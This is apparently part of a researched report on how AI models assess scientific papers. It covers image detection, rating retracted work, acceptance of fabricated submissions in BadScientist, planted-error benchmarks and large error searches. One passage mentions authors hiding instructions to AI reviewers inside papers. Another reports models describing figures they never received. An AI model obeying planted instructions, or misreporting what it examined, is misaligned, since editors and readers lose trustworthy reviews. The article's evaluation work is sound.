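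A filter also can't remove a paper from a model that has already finished training. Retrieval tools, however, can check a paper's status every time they use it, and another of Gracia's experiments suggests that they should pass the result on to the model. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. The labels made the task easy, and Gracia did not test whether they would also work in training data.

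Alber's team instead checked the model's answers with a program that compared its medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This could work well for common treatments, but a paper mill's claim about an obscure gene may be missing from the graph whether it is true or false.

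Developers could also give more weight to papers from journals with good records. The rate of duplicated images in Bik's survey differed widely between journals, so a paper's source is some evidence of its reliability. However, Dana-Farber's settlement involved an article in *Nature Medicine*, which any such system would probably rank highly. Honest researchers who publish in less selective journals would also have less influence on what models learn.

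Linking each claim to its raw data would let a retrieval tool show users whether anyone can check the result. The link would not prove that the data are real, and a model given only the text would not process them. Requiring links would also exclude most honest work, since few of the papers Kroon and colleagues examined included even full-length blots.

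## AI models as assessors of papers and figures

Scientists and journals also ask general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to assess papers. This can mean at least four different tasks. Suppose an author has used AI to reverse the bands in a blot, so that a useless drug appears to work:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Recognise a generated or AI-edited image | Notice traces or mistakes that the generator left in the blot |
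| Check the figure against the text and data | Notice a graph or sentence that contradicts the reversed bands |
| Judge the paper's quality | Decide whether the question matters and the methods could answer it |
| Review the submission | Weigh all of this and recommend whether to publish |

A model can succeed at one task and fail at another. Checking whether a fake image is consistent with the paper's graph finds nothing wrong if the forger changed the graph to match. A model that rates the same paper from its abstract may rate it highly, because the abstract describes a well-designed experiment with a clear result.

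### Recognising generated images

The *Radiology* study that tested radiologists on generated X-rays also tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on the same task. According to RSNA, the models' accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on the set with images from ChatGPT and from 52% to 89% on the chest X-rays with images from RoentGen. The weakest model did little better than guessing, though newer models may do better.

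GPT-4o missed some of the ChatGPT images, which it had generated, but it detected far more of them than the Google and Meta models did. A model has no record of the images it has generated for other users, so it has to classify them by their appearance. Asking ChatGPT whether it made an image is therefore much less reliable than checking for the watermark that OpenAI now adds.

### Checking figures against the text

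*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some changed a number in the abstract so it no longer matched the results, and others made the text describe a figure wrongly. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

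Giving the models the figures made them worse at finding errors. In ordinary reviews, Qwen found 11% of the errors from the text alone and 6% when it also had the figures. Pixtral's rate fell from 18% to 14%. Both models also scored the papers higher when they had the figures. Nine of the errors could be found only by looking at a figure, and neither model reliably checked any of them against the picture. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had never received, so an editor can't take a comment about a figure as evidence that the model looked at it.

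Both models are far behind the current ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well at spotting reuse in pairs of figures, but that is a different task from checking a picture against text. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker on GPT-5 that caught 61.9% of the mistakes they had planted in tables and figures. That category includes wrong sums and captions, which a model can often find without interpreting an image. There is therefore little evidence on whether newer models can check a micrograph against the text.

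### Rating papers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate 217 retracted or questioned papers from only their titles and abstracts, using the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment. The model never mentioned the problems with these papers, and it gave 73% of the papers an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

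The team had also mistakenly submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so the model could evidently take a retraction into account when its input included the notice.

Not all of the high ratings are errors, because some of the 217 papers had only been corrected or questioned, and a retraction for an ethical violation may leave the findings intact. The team therefore also extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and the model labelled the claim false in only 1.1%. One claim it endorsed, about the earliest known species of cheetah, was based on a forged fossil and came from a paper retracted in 2012. Its answers about Covid-19 were more cautious and consistently cast doubt on three claims.

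Models can also be far too critical. Thelwall asked three downloadable models whether papers in eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods. Gemma 3 answered yes for 97% to 100% of the papers, depending on the journal, and GPT OSS for 58% to 95%. Thelwall looked at some of the claimed errors in 30 papers. Some claims were wrong and others were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two papers had a more serious claimed error that seemed plausible.

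A model may praise a retracted paper when asked about its quality, and a model asked to look for errors may find fault with almost any paper. These results came from different models, but they suggest that the wording of the question can affect the assessment more than the paper does.

Alharbi's models had the related problem of giving accepted and rejected papers almost the same scores. Human reviewers gave papers that the conference clearly rejected an average of 3.4 out of 10, and those it clearly accepted 6.8. The models, working from the text alone, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Lowering all their scores by three points would make the ratings less generous but would not help an editor tell good papers from bad ones.

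An AI model's written review of a paper can be useful even when its score is not. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers did better than the best human reviewers in some respects but had recurring weaknesses.

### Reviewing fabricated submissions

AI reviewing is already common. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a survey by *Nature* in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules. At ICLR 2026, an AI-text detector flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). Some authors have responded by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and in experiments such instructions have changed reviews.

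In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers about experiments that never took place. GPT-5 invented results on topics in AI research, plotted them and wrote the papers. Each paper used one or more tactics to look convincing, such as claiming extraordinary improvements or polishing the statistics. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed every paper, and the team averaged their scores.

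The team set one acceptance threshold to match ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of about 32%. Under it, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fake papers, depending on the strategy. Under a slightly lower threshold, they accepted between 49% and 82%. Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements were accepted most often under both thresholds. Their 67% acceptance rate under the first was about twice ICLR's rate.

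At least one of the three AI reviewers flagged integrity concerns in 31% to 52% of the fake papers, depending on the strategy. But the models did not lower their scores accordingly. Even o3, which raised by far the most concerns, gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged.

Jiang's team then mixed 50 fakes with 50 real papers and told the models to look for fabrication:

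| Model and task | Fakes flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, detection only | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o3, detection as part of a review | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24.0% | 12.0% |

The most accurate of these, o3 when it also wrote a review, was correct 67% of the time. But if 1 in 100 submissions were fabricated, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Adding the detection task to the review also raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 44%.

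*BadScientist* is strong evidence that these three models could not protect a journal from invented results, but weaker evidence about AI review of biomedical papers, because its fake papers contained plots rather than images of blots or tissue sections. The experiment also had no human reviewers, who might have accepted many of the same papers, since human reviewers passed more than 600 tadpole papers.

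### Newer reviewers and planted errors

Models have since become much better at finding mistakes. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test with 713 planted errors that each undermined a paper's main claims, GPT-5 did best, identifying 39.1%. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tracked progress on a test with errors in public policy studies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found the planted error in 99% of papers that contained only one.

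Results still depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. They gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. They also tested Skepthical, a system they had built from several models, which runs code to check calculations and reads the cited papers. The table shows the share of errors found:

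| Reviewer | Astrophysics papers | Machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

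The team also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers to look for false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly wrong. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. These rates rely largely on judgments by other AI models and leave out flags rated ambiguous.

Planted errors are easier to find than fraud in one important way, because they contradict something the reviewer can check, such as another number in the paper, a rule of algebra or a cited source. A careful forger makes the invented numbers, figures and text agree. The newer models would probably catch careless fabrications more often than the models in *BadScientist* did, but neither of the newer tests measured how often they would accept a consistent fabrication.

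### Searching the literature for errors

The same ability to find contradictions has worked better in searches of published work, where people can check each reported mistake before anyone acts on it. Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and reported an average of 4.7 per paper. They checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most of the mistakes were minor.

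If that share held for the whole collection, about 2,000 of the nearly 12,000 flags would be false. In a separate test, the checker found only 60% of the 90 mistakes the team had planted.

Smaller projects have found real errors too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen papers. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, including one in Castillo-Ramirez's own work. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the known errors in 26 flawed papers in mathematics and computer science. Human authors had made these errors, so the test didn't rely on planted mistakes being realistic.

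In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the detailed search covered only 659 papers, which means an average of more than one major error per paper. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a statement that simulations matched observations, and Torrey considered that statement generous but supported by evidence. Experts have checked too few of the 872 to estimate the false-alarm rate, but "major error" was clearly the wrong label for some of them.

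Some searches look for measurements that match a miscalculated value. Chemists often report a compound's calculated mass beside the mass they measured. If the correct mass is 195.0877 units but a chemist miscalculates it as 195.1077, an accurate instrument would still give about 195.0877. A chemist who reports a measurement of 195.1079 may have invented it or copied the wrong number into the table. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that the chemist Christmann searched 3,000 files of supporting data with an AI-powered tool and found miscalculated values that measurements appeared to confirm.

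Copied numbers are another sign of fabrication. A developer named Englund wrote a program that looks for repeated blocks of values in public spreadsheets. It had checked about 180 spreadsheets by October 2025, according to Manifund's *Grant from ACX Grants 2025*. Retraction Watch's *Bloodhound code sniffs out copied-and-pasted numerical data* (2026) reports that Englund has found 18 data sets with duplications that may be serious enough to need correction, including one from an influential paper on Parkinson's disease. Such a search could expose a forger even when the figure generated from the copied data is flawless.

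False alarms matter most when a search is very large. Researchers at Columbia University used AI to verify 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as likely fakes, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. A system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 genuine references would have produced more than 9,000 false alarms, over twice the number of likely fakes reported.

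### When similar models write and review

A paper mill could use one model to write a paper, generate its figures and revise it, and a journal could use a similar model to review it. The two models may have been trained on largely the same papers and images. If the first generates a fake result because it resembles many published ones, the second may rate it as plausible for the same reason.

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss half of all fakes, 12.5% of fakes will get past all three when their errors are independent, but 50% will when they miss the same ones. Thelwall's test of models' knowledge of retractions suggests that models from different companies share gaps in that knowledge. Of the 161 retracted papers, 125 went unidentified by all three models, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent.

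AI reviewers may also favour AI-written papers, though there is less evidence for this. *AI for Auto-Research* cites a study that attributes the apparent preference mostly to models' leniency towards weak work in general. In *BadScientist*, the writer and all the reviewers were OpenAI models, so the study did not test whether another company's models would have been stricter.

As with image detectors, a forger with access to the AI reviewer could keep trying new versions of a paper until one passes. Jiang's team did not allow this. If each version had an independent 32% chance of acceptance, a forger who tried five would have an 85% chance of getting at least one accepted.

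Similar models can still check each other if they have evidence from outside the manuscript. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code. A reviewer that runs the code doesn't have to judge a result by how plausible it sounds.

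### What a sound assessor needs

An assessor needs the raw data and, where the result depends on a program, the code. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports that a US company used AI agents to repeat the experiments in papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. Failures were often due to missing files or outdated software rather than fraud. But one paper reported that its method trained 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the figure for the released model was 6.31%. A reviewer could not have found this discrepancy from an internally consistent manuscript. The equivalent check for a blot is to compare the figure with the uncropped membrane image and the instrument file.

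A model may not use the sources it can access. Zubeldia's team gave the AI agent Claude Code a way to download cited papers, but it never did so in the astrophysics test. In that test, Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code with the detailed instructions. A journal that wants a model to examine the raw data should therefore require this step and record whether it happened.

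The assessor also needs the current retraction status of the paper and of the work it relies on, which a model's training often doesn't provide.

A flag is more useful if the assessor's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the flags it makes with 80% confidence are right. The assessor has to be calibrated separately for each kind of problem. Across the leading systems in Zubeldia's test, 3% of flags about general issues were false, compared with 67% of mathematical flags on machine-learning papers. For flags about suspected fabrication, the confidence also has to reflect how rare fakes are among the papers being checked.

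A person must be responsible for any accusation. Jiang and colleagues recommend that journals treat an AI flag as a reason for further checking, presume that authors are innocent and let them appeal. They also want a senior reviewer to approve any flagged paper before acceptance, because a reviewer model could raise a concern and still recommend acceptance. Models may wrongly flag authors more often when their writing differs from the training data, such as people writing in a second language.

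The person responsible needs enough expertise to reject a mistaken flag and enough authority to request the original files. Castillo-Ramirez checked every flag before reporting that the errors were real. In the astrophysics search, outside experts had to find the AI's mistakes after the accusations became public.
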